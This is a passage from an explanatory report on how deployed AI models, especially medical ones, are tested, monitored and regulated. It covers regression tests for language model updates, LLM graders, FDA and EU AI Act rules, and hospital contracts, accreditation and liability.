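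Monitoring a sample of conversations can catch common errors but may miss rare, severe ones. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one in 1,000 of them. Clinicians who read 200 random conversations have an 82% chance of finding no dangerous advice, even though 100 people have received it. They would have to read about 3,000 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case. Reviewers also need a way to learn the outcome, and a person who follows bad advice at home may never contact the company. Relying on monitoring is reasonable for an assistant whose mistakes a clinician will probably catch, but a poor choice for software that tells people whether to call an ambulance.

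The consultation closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but wants them refined, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful products. In a letter to the FDA, the trade group CTA says that few protocols exist for deciding who should monitor these tools in healthcare, or how.

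### Keeping track of the version

To monitor a language model, a developer must first know which version is running. Suppliers often offer a general name that always leads to their latest model, alongside names for fixed versions. Using a fixed version, which is called version pinning, prevents the developer from being moved to a new model without warning, though suppliers eventually retire old versions. Changes to the product's standing instructions, its safety filters or the documents it searches can also alter the answers, so the developer should record the versions of the model and all these other parts with each answer.

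A developer's contract with its supplier matters as much as the software. In its paper, the FDA asks what agreements and technical controls would let a developer detect a supplier's changes and respond to them. The National Law Review advises developers to secure timely notice and access to safety-related information. The FDA also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential details with it, including what notice of updates they promise, and that product developers could cite that file. According to Innolitics, the FDA concedes in the paper that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose anything.

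Before moving to a new version, the developer should run a regression test, which puts the same questions to both versions and looks for answers that got worse. The total score isn't enough. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the new one corrects 40 of its mistakes but gets 60 other questions wrong that the old one got right. The total falls only to 880, which could be chance if the two versions had answered different questions. Because they answered the same ones, the developer can compare the 60 new errors with the 40 corrections:

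$$z = \frac{60-40}{\sqrt{60+40}} = 2$$

Consider an updated medical model that makes 60 new errors and corrects 40 old ones. If the two versions were equally accurate, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 5% of the time. Doctors should also read the 60 new errors, since recommending one fatal dose matters more than correcting 40 trivial mistakes. Some answers will change at random between runs, so the developer should run the old version twice to learn how many changes to expect.

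Innolitics suggests repeating such a test every night to catch changes that the supplier hasn't announced. This should reveal a broad decline quickly, but it is less sensitive to a narrow one. If only five of 200 nightly questions concern insulin, getting all five wrong lowers the score by at most 2.5 percentage points. The developer should therefore track results on high-risk topics separately. It should also make sure that the supplier doesn't train on the questions, because that would contaminate the test.

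A developer can reduce retesting by giving the model less to decide. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that, as Innolitics describes it, uses a language model for the conversation but contains a fixed protocol. If the developer replaces the language model, the new one might misunderstand a patient, but it can't change the protocol.

### Who grades the answers?

Regression tests use questions that somebody thought of in advance, so clinicians also need to read samples of real conversations. But a transcript can look successful even when the user drew the wrong conclusion. In the British experiment, a reviewer who checked only whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition would have counted about two thirds of conversations as successes, twice the share of participants who identified one after the conversation. Reviewers also need to know what the user understood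 and did, and the simplest way to find out is to ask a sample of users.

Reading answers takes time, so many developers have a second language model grade them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, roughly as often as people agreed with each other. The questions were general, though, and choosing the better of two answers is a different task from recognising a dangerous one.

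A simpler grader can be very accurate if its task is narrow. Bean and colleagues used a program to check the conditions participants typed against the doctors' list, allowing for spelling mistakes. It made four errors on 200 answers that people had also scored by hand. The program only had to recognise the names of conditions, whereas a grader of medical advice has to judge whether the advice is sound.

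A grader's agreement with experts, like accuracy, is misleading when the cases that matter are rare. Suppose experts find dangerous advice in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and a grader catches 90 of those but wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the safe ones. It agrees with the experts 97.9% of the time, while a grader that calls every conversation safe agrees 99% of the time. Developers should therefore report a grader's sensitivity and specificity, not its overall agreement.

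This grader flags 288 conversations, or 2.88%, although only 1% are dangerous. In principle the developer can correct for this:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged}-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}-(1-\text{specificity})} = \frac{0.0288-0.02}{0.90-0.02} = 1\%$$

But the correction depends heavily on the grader's specificity. Innolitics suggests that experts could grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and leave the rest to a model. If experts check the grader on 1,000 safe conversations and it wrongly flags 20, its true rate of false flags could be from 1.2% to 3.1%. The estimated share of dangerous conversations then ranges from zero to almost 2%. If experts instead read 1,000 random conversations themselves and found ten dangerous ones, the range would be about 0.5% to 1.8%.

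The grader is far more useful for finding errors than for counting them. Clinicians who read the 288 flagged conversations will find 90 dangerous ones, compared with about three among 288 chosen at random. They still need to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations to find out what the grader misses.

The FDA's paper would require graders to be independent of both the product's developer and the model's supplier, even when the grader is a language model. A second copy of the same model would probably accept many of the first copy's mistakes. Models from different suppliers may also share mistakes because they are trained on much of the same text, so clinicians have to recheck the grader after each update.

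## What do regulators already require?

Companies don't have to follow the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI. Rules for other kinds of model are more developed, but much of what regulators have written about monitoring is still guidance or a proposal. If a company breaks the law, a regulator can punish it or take its product off the market. Guidance describes how the regulator would like companies to comply with the law, but they can usually comply in another way. A proposal has no force until it is adopted.

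To protect patients, a rule has to specify what evidence the developer needs before anyone uses the model, what someone must measure afterwards, who must act on the results, and what happens if they don't. Most rules are clearer about the evidence needed before use than about the rest.

### Clearance in the United States

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission. The developer has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use, such as alerting doctors to suspected strokes on scans. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the developer must also show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

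A new type of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so it goes through the De Novo route. The FDA can then set special requirements for it and for later devices of the same type. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. The developer must show that the device itself is safe and effective, without relying on its similarity to a device already on sale.

Under substantial equivalence, the developer doesn't have to show that patients do better with the device than without it. Standards can also slip gradually. Suppose a stroke model finds 90% of cases, and the detection rate of each of its next five successors is three percentage points lower than the last, a difference that a small test could easily miss. The fifth successor would find only 75% of cases, even though each model looked equivalent to the one it was compared with. This is a weakness of the method but not an established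 trend, and an FDA reviewer who compared the fifth successor with the original would notice the drop.

The public record makes it hard to judge the evidence behind these clearances. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined every AI device that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. For most devices, neither the clearance summary nor a peer-reviewed article gave a study design, and most of the designs reported were retrospective. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, found detailed performance results for only 46.1% of 692 devices, and no information about the ages of the people studied for 81.6%. Companies may have given the FDA more than the agency published. But a hospital with mostly elderly patients can't tell from a summary that omits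 ages whether the developer tested the model on elderly people.

Some software doesn't need FDA clearance. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that advise clinicians, provided that they don't analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without clearance.

### Updates under a change plan

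A developer normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to a device. This is awkward when a model has got worse because its patients have changed, since retraining may be the obvious repair. In 2022 Congress gave developers another option, the predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes a developer expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

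The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that developers can make planned changes without a new review only if the device remains safe and effective, and that the plan must include performance requirements and certain labelling or notices about the changes. Any other significant change still needs a review. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that developers can submit a plan through any of the three routes to market.

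The FDA's guidance on writing a predetermined change control plan is not binding, but an authorised plan limits what the developer can change without permission. The agency finalised the guidance in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software*, 2024) and reissued it in August 2025.

The protection a plan gives depends on its test. Suppose a plan lets the developer release a retrained sepsis model if it finds at least 170 (85%) of the 200 sepsis cases in a test set. A version with a true detection rate of only 80% has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries 20 such versions and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is better than even. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test cases for each one. It would also compare every version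 with the original, because comparing each version only with the previous one allows performance to decline gradually, as it can through a chain of predicates.

A change plan also covers only what the developer does to the product, not changes at the hospital that can make the model worse.

### Monitoring duties for American devices

After any device goes on sale in the United States, its maker has to investigate complaints and tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to. The maker also has to report malfunctions that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries too. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that such duties still apply to AI devices.

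None of these general duties requires anyone to count the cases a model misses. If the developer says a model finds 90% of cancers and it misses one in ten, the model is working as described, so a particular miss isn't obviously a malfunction. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* observes that surveillance focuses on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths rather than on whether a device still performs well. The paper's example is a hospital switching to a scanner with a stronger magnet, which can make a model less accurate without breaking anything.

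The resulting reports are of little use for judging models. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* studied the FDA's public database of these reports for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. It found that many fields were blank and that entries were often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The database also didn't show whether a model's training and validation data were representative. In the study of cleared devices, 5.2% had reports of harm or malfunction and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower rates than for other devices that took the 510(k) route. AI devices may be safer, but the rates would also be low if people rarely noticed or reported errors.

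The FDA can impose stronger duties for particular devices. It can order a company to study a device in use if the device's failure would be likely to have serious consequences for health. It can also make such a study a condition of premarket approval, or include monitoring in the special requirements for a type of device. A company that ignores these duties breaks the law, and the FDA can seek to stop sales. But the duties apply only if the FDA imposes them, and a typical 510(k) clearance doesn't include an order to keep measuring accuracy.

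This helps to explain the 9% figure for surveillance plans that Dolin and colleagues cite. It comes from Muralidharan and colleagues, whose narrower finding was that 9.0% of the 692 devices, or about 62, "contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance". The public documents therefore described this relatively strong kind of follow-up for very few devices, but the other 91% may still have been monitored. The review ends in 2023, before the FDA began to say more about monitoring.

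In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance under which manufacturers should have a plan to detect and respond to changes in an AI device's performance. This would fill the main gap in the general duties, but as guidance it would not be binding. An FDA agenda lists the final version on the second of the agency's two priority lists. MedTech Dive reported in spring 2026 that the head of the FDA's device centre still planned to issue it. She also said that developers should validate a model in the population it is meant for. This is good advice, but a developer could follow it by running a held-out test on archived records from that population.

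### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further by requiring monitoring by law. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Four of its articles are the most relevant to testing and monitoring.

| Article | Who has to act | Main duties | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Developer | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and state the accuracy in the instructions | How accurate is accurate enough |
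| 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse data on performance in use, under a written plan | Which measures to use and how often |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, have trained people oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if it appears to be dangerous | What to measure, unless the instructions specify it |
| 73 | Developer | Report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone may have died as a result | How anyone finds errors that nobody has noticed |

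Article 26 gives the hospital some of the responsibility that American device law mostly leaves with the manufacturer. However, the hospital has to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If those instructions require only a check that the software is running, the hospital could comply without ever comparing a prediction with an outcome. Article 72 is more promising, because the developer needs data from use to show that the system still meets the legal requirements. But much of that data has to come from hospitals, which may not have recorded the outcomes.

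The AI Act also requires developers to test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds that they defined beforehand. They therefore can't set the pass mark after seeing the score, as happens in ad hoc validation. Developers still choose the thresholds, and an outside assessor has to judge whether they are appropriate.

Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Authorities can also restrict a system or take it off the market.

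### Delays and exemptions

Articles 15 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them along with most other duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, for which the law firm CMS gives medical devices as an example. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Without standards, a developer has little guidance on what "appropriate" accuracy means.

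Articles 72 and 73, which the amendment did not postpone, have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Their monitoring and reporting duties probably have little practical effect yet, because they cover only high-risk systems and the article that defines those systems has been delayed. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template for developers. Under the original law, the template would have been binding. Lawmakers wanted to let companies fit monitoring to their own organisation. This is reasonable, since a sepsis alert and a mammography model need different measures, but it also leaves more room for weak plans.

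A large exemption covers systems already on sale. If a developer lawfully sells the first unit before the new duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A device first sold in July 2028 could therefore go to new hospitals in 2035 without the developer or the hospitals having to meet the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

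This exemption suits a predictive model less well than a machine that stays safe if nobody alters it, because a model's calibration can decline even when nobody changes the model, as happened with Kopanitsa's four systems. The exemption also gives developers a reason to avoid improvements that would bring a model under the new duties. Neither the amended article nor its accompanying explanation settles whether routine retraining counts as a significant change to the design.

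### Overlap with European device law

An exempt medical model still has to comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence before sale, a surveillance plan, and reports of serious incidents. It also requires clinical follow-up after sale, though the amount can vary with the device's purpose and risks. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* concluded in 2024 that systematic, continuing assessment of radiology models had mostly not happened despite this duty. Academic researchers and others had studied how a stroke-detection product performed in use, but regulations had not required those studies.

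Developers won't need two separate approvals, because the independent organisation that assesses a device will also check the AI Act's requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that developers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. It can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 in this way, so the accuracy requirement could shrink for medical devices. This power does not cover hospitals' duties under Article 26 or the monitoring duty under Article 72.

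For medical devices, the AI Act requires an incident report only when the incident breaches rules that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. Injuries are reported through the system for medical devices. If someone notices that a model misses more cancers in one ethnic group, both kinds of report might be required.

The AI Act already required a written agreement under which a supplier gives developers who build products on its model the information and technical access they need to comply. The European Union has now made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine, which should help those developers, but the duty will not apply until the delayed application dates. The FDA's discussion paper only includes a question about such agreements.

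The amendment also lets developers of AI medical devices test them in real conditions before sale, subject to the AI Act's safeguards. This could make silent trials easier to arrange, but it doesn't require them. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed leaving medical devices largely to their own sector law, as the amendment has already done for machinery.

### Device surveillance in the United Kingdom

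Great Britain strengthened its surveillance rules for all medical devices on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must now keep a surveillance plan for each device, collect information about its safety and performance throughout its life, and look for trends in incidents. They have 15 days to report most serious incidents, down from 30, and less time to report deaths and serious threats to public health. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the rules, can restrict a device or require a recall. The rules don't cover Northern Ireland, which follows EU device law.

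These duties are broader than the American ones because the manufacturer has to look for information, not just handle what arrives. But they were written for everything from bandages to pacemakers, and they don't specify how to measure a model's sensitivity or how many cases to check. A manufacturer could satisfy them by sending questionnaires to hospitals, receive few complaints and learn almost nothing about missed diagnoses. A plan with random audits would also satisfy them and be far more informative.

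The UK has also been moving towards conditional authorisation, in which a regulator allows a product onto the market provided the company collects more evidence. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 shifting oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use. Harvey thinks this could benefit patients and developers, but only if somebody enforces and pays for the monitoring.

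Conditional authorisation can be stricter than ordinary approval or much more lenient, depending on what happens if the required evidence doesn't arrive. Suppose the MHRA allowed a sepsis alert for a year while the company measured how many cases the alert found. If the permission ended automatically unless the results met a stated criterion, the company would have a strong reason to collect them. If the MHRA instead had to prove that the alert was dangerous before withdrawing permission, missing data would favour the company.

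### Crash reports and safety cases for automated vehicles

American federal law doesn't require approval of an automated driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mainly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how well software drives. Some states, including California, require permits.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) instead relies heavily on oversight after vehicles are on the road. An order first issued in 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles, and the agency can investigate defects and require recalls. This works better than incident reporting in medicine because crashes are much easier to notice than missed diagnoses. But the order doesn't require companies to publish how many miles their vehicles drove, which is why Teoh and colleagues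 couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case.

In the UK, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs authorisation before it can legally drive itself, and a named company is responsible for how it drives. The government must write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is harder to meet and to measure than the one in Waymo's comparisons, which is the average human driver. The company will have to keep giving the authorities information, and they will be able to fine it or suspend the authorisation. The government has planned to start running the full system in 2027.

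International rules also combine several kinds of evidence. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Approval authorities examine the manufacturer's safety analysis and how it manages safety, and they test the vehicle on a track and on the road. In January 2026, a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving more generally, based on a safety case, a safety management system and reports from vehicles in use. The United States doesn't take part in the UN's approval system, so the UN rules don't bind companies there.

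### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators require manufacturers to show that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, and they require airlines and manufacturers to report dangerous occurrences even if nobody is hurt. It is hard to show that a trained model meets the first standard. Engineers normally trace each part of an aircraft's software back to a written requirement, but they can't do this for the millions of numbers inside a neural network, because no single number corresponds to a requirement.

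The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a replacement called learning assurance. The developer first defines the operational domain, then shows that the training and test data cover it. The developer must also justify the training method, verify the trained model on separate data, and check that the model behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. EASA set out this approach in guidance in 2024 and in a formal proposal in November 2025. The 2024 guidance covers only models that stop learning before they enter service.

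A held-out test is one step in this process, and the developer has to explain why the test cases represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. For example, a good overall score for detecting runways would not be enough for an aircraft meant to land in winter if the data contained hardly any snow. The approach can't measure a failure rate of one per billion hours, so a learned component will usually need a safer system around it.

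The EU's AI Act mostly doesn't apply to aircraft directly. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. How strict the requirements for aircraft will be depends on aviation rules that the EU has yet to adopt.

### Models in American banks

Banks have managed the risks of statistical models for longer than hospitals have. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the best-known American guidance, which dated from 2011. Two other bank regulators adopted the same text. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

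The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes much of what is missing from medical rules. It recommends that banks consider testing a model on data from a later period as well as on held-out data. Validation usually comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Independent experts should have enough influence to get a model changed, which regulators call "effective challenge". Banks should also validate products from outside suppliers, even if the suppliers won't disclose the code or data.

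After a model goes into use, the bank should compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default, and 260 did. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 28 either way, so the bank should investigate. It might recalibrate the model or add a margin to every prediction until it can build a better model. In a recession, many borrowers may default for the same reason, so the 60 additional defaults don't prove that the model was badly built, but the bank still needs to respond to them.

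The guidance's weakness is that it contains no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the aim is to fit the effort to each bank's risks, size and complexity. This flexibility spares a small bank from elaborate checks on a minor model, but it also allows a bank to do too little.

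The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks are supposed to decide for themselves how to control them.

### Where would a held-out score be enough?

None of these sets of rules makes a single accuracy figure the only condition for using a model. Developers must also address matters such as labelling, cybersecurity or design controls. The important difference between them is whether a held-out score could be the only substantial evidence of a model's performance.

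| Rules | Could a held-out score be the main evidence of performance before use? | Does anyone have to measure performance in use? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) clearance | Often, if it shows equivalence to the predicate | Not as a general duty, though the FDA can require it for particular devices |
| EU device law and AI Act | Possibly, if the assessor accepts past cases as adequate clinical evidence | Yes, but the developer chooses most of the measures and the AI Act's main duties are delayed |
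| British device rules | Possibly, for the same reason | The manufacturer has to collect performance data, with no set measure |
| US federal vehicle rules | No driving score is required | Companies have to report crashes, not crash rates |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Unlikely, because the whole vehicle has to meet the safety standard | Yes, once the system is fully in operation |
| EASA's proposed approach | No, because the developer also has to justify the data, the training and the system around the model | Yes, if EASA's proposals become binding |
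| US banking guidance | Not if the bank follows it, but regulators don't enforce it | Recommended, not required |

The 510(k) route comes closest to requiring only a held-out score. If the predicate device reached the market with evidence from archived scans, the developer of a similar model can often rely on archived scans too. A careful reviewer may ask for data from several hospitals, results by subgroup or a comparison with radiologists, but showing substantial equivalence doesn't automatically require a silent trial or a study of whether patients benefit.

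European law appears stricter as written, but an assessor could accept a retrospective test for a low-risk use. Accepting one can be sensible for software that only measures heart volume, but is much less sensible for an alert that changes which patients get treated first.

Medical device rules generally don't require a hospital to test an authorised model on its own patients before using it. A regulator can authorise a model for a whole country on evidence from a few hospitals, and another hospital can then use it without checking whether it works there, unless an accreditor, an insurer or the hospital's own policy requires a local test.

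## How could institutions make monitoring happen?

A hospital can count its models' errors even where no law requires it. To do so, it needs someone who has both the data and a reason to look, and usually nobody does.

### Why faults go unmeasured

The developer of a sepsis alert can inspect and repair the model, but doesn't know which patients turned out to have sepsis. The hospital can find out, but it usually can't inspect the model or rerun an old version, and its doctors and analysts have other work to do.

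Neither the developer nor the hospital gains much by finding a fault. The developer may lose sales, and the hospital may have to replace a product it has paid for. Most of the benefit goes to future patients, who will never know that anyone checked. The health effects of AI tools often go unmeasured because evaluations are "extremely challenging or not required", according to a 2025 report from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA, quoted in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026).

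Monitoring is also harder for small hospitals, which have fewer people to do the work and may need years to see enough patients. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 109 true cases of sepsis, and staff have to review about 1,680 patients to find them. At 15 minutes per patient, that is 420 hours of work, whether the hospital has 25 beds or 1,000.

### What hospitals report

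The best figures come from a national survey by the American Hospital Association. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into their patient-record systems in 2024. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 82% had checked at least a few of them for accuracy on local data, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after introducing them. Fewer had done so for most or all of their models:

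| Hospitals that checked most or all models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Market-leading record system | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Any other record system | 52% | 45% | 49% |

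Whether a hospital belongs to a system makes a much bigger difference than its size. The question's wording may explain part of this, because tests on data from the hospital "or health system" counted. If a system tests a model at its largest hospital, the managers of its 20 smaller ones can all answer yes. Testing at one hospital may be a sensible use of scarce staff, but a threshold that suits one hospital can miss many cases at another, as happened with the second version of Epic's sepsis model.

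The survey probably overstates how much useful checking hospitals do. Only about half of hospitals responded, and the question didn't specify a method, so one comparison on 50 patients several years ago could count. On the other hand, some of the unchecked models only predict missed appointments or simplify billing, where errors rarely injure anyone.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that in the same survey, 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three kinds of check on most or all of those models, while 32.6% did none of the three that widely. Of this second group, 28% were already using generative AI. A year later, 77% of all hospitals were using it, according to Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. A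 hospital that couldn't keep up with checking its predictive models may now have to check chatbots and note-writing software too.

More hospitals began checking their models without being required to. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that checked most or all of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, which describes an analysis of the 2023 survey, reports that local testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had built their own models. A hospital that builds a model has full access to it and employs people who understand it.

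### Purchase contracts

A hospital has the most influence over a developer before it signs the contract. It could insist on terms like these:

| Term | What it allows the hospital to do | How a developer could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies every score, with its inputs and the model version | Compare predictions with outcomes | Offer only a dashboard of averages |
| The developer gives 30 days' notice of updates | Run both versions on the same patients | Call a major change a minor fix |
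| The hospital may publish its results | Warn other hospitals | Demand the right to approve publications |
| The hospital may stop using the model, and stop paying, if sensitivity falls below 75% | Withdraw a bad model without losing money | Keep control of how sensitivity is measured |

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, advises hospitals to ask how the developer tested the model, whether the developer will validate it on a sample that resembles local patients, and who will monitor it. It also recommends a right to audit developers, but only to check that they are using patient data as agreed, so a hospital that wants to audit accuracy has to negotiate that right separately.

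Contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many contain such terms or whether hospitals enforce them. A single rural hospital is unlikely to get a company as large as Epic to rewrite its standard terms, but a group of hospitals that buy together has a better chance.

A right to withdraw a model is useless if nobody at the hospital can exercise it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety organisation ECRI, told buyers in November 2026 to decide in advance who can take a device offline. He also doubted that a nominal human check offers much protection. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray, but unless someone audits those checks, it won't know how many of the model's errors the doctor catches.

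### Accreditation

The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of American hospitals. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) explains that hospitals need accreditation to bill public and private insurers. A monitoring standard from the Commission could therefore reach thousands of hospitals, and it could also cover software that never needed FDA clearance.

So far the Joint Commission has encouraged monitoring without requiring it. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, it had not made its guidance a condition of accreditation. In June 2026 it launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals that have suitable governance, monitoring and training. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that the programme doesn't certify individual AI products. Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest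 health network, was the first to earn the certificate, according to its *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026).

It is too early to know whether certified hospitals detect more faults. Even once more hospitals are certified, simply comparing them with uncertified ones will be misleading, because hospitals that volunteer for certification probably monitored their models better to begin with.

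Hospitals could evade an accreditation standard by producing documents without monitoring their models. A committee can meet every month without ever seeing an error rate. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing two models at random and asking for the latest sensitivity of each, the number of confirmed cases behind it, and what the hospital did after the last alarm. They could also ask who was responsible for evaluating the models. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said that several people or groups were accountable for this, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to banking, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors check each other's work. Sharing responsibility helps only if each person or group has a distinct job.

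### Payment

Insurers could refuse to pay for a model until someone shows that it helps patients. Lunde, who found outcome studies for only three of 1,357 AI devices, lists misaligned financial incentives among the reasons for the lack of rigorous evaluation. The study proposes that Medicare and other insurers tie payment to demonstrated benefit, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. The 34 registered trials, 32 of them led by companies, focused heavily on accuracy, so insurers would have to specify which patient outcomes they wanted.

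The proposal would give a company a strong reason to pay for a proper trial, but it is untested for most hospital AI. It also wouldn't affect models that insurers don't pay for separately. An insurer can withhold a separate fee for an AI reading of a scan, but a hospital usually buys a sepsis alert out of its general budget.

A single trial also can't show that a model still works three years later. Insurers could base payment on yearly results instead, but then whoever reports them has a reason to make them look good. Suppose an alert found 98 of 140 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 70%. If the hospital drops 20 of the missed patients from the count as doubtful cases, sensitivity rises to 82%, though no patient is better off.

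### Liability and insurance

Courts judge doctors and hospitals by what a reasonable doctor or hospital would have done, and guidance from respected organisations can influence that standard. Palmieri and colleagues therefore expect the new guidance to affect lawsuits even while it is voluntary. A doctor could cite it to argue that checking the model was the hospital's job. A hospital that couldn't afford the checks would be in a difficult position, although courts may take its resources into account.

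Lawsuits are poorly suited to gradual declines in a model's performance. A patient whose sepsis went undetected first has to learn that a model was involved. If sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%, the model misses 30 of every 100 cases, but it would have missed 20 of them anyway. Without other evidence, the chance that the decline harmed a particular patient among those 30 is one in three. Civil courts usually require proof that a fault more likely than not caused the harm, so all 30 patients could lose.

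Liability might even discourage monitoring, because a hospital that measures a decline and keeps using the model creates evidence against itself that it wouldn't have if it had never measured. Courts could remove this advantage of not measuring by treating it as negligence. American law gives some protection to reports that hospitals share with federally listed patient safety organisations, which makes looking for faults less risky.

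Insurers that cover hospitals against such lawsuits could make monitoring a condition of cover. But they need data on past claims to estimate risk. Swiss Re could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because crashes quickly lead to claims, whereas a missed diagnosis may lead to a claim years later or never. With so little data, an insurer might just have hospitals fill in a questionnaire instead of requiring monitoring.

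### Approvals that expire

A regulator could let a model's authorisation lapse unless the developer submits results from the model's use. The developer would then have to persuade hospitals to share outcomes, perhaps by offering a discount that would pay for some of their work.

Experience with drugs suggests that the deadline has to be firm. The FDA grants some drugs early approval on the condition that the company later completes a trial to confirm the benefit. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that about a third of the unfinished trials were past their planned completion date. Congress responded that year by letting the FDA require companies to start the trial before approval. A regulator could similarly require signed agreements with hospitals before authorising a model.

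Developers could still submit results only from their best customers. In the earlier example of a model tested at five hospitals, the average AUROC was 0.77, but the best two hospitals averaged 0.815. The regulator should therefore choose the hospitals, preferably at random.

### Pooling cases

No contract or deadline can give a small hospital enough patients. A shared registry, to which many hospitals send results in the same form, can. If a check needs $n$ cases and each of $k$ hospitals contributes $m$ cases a month, it takes

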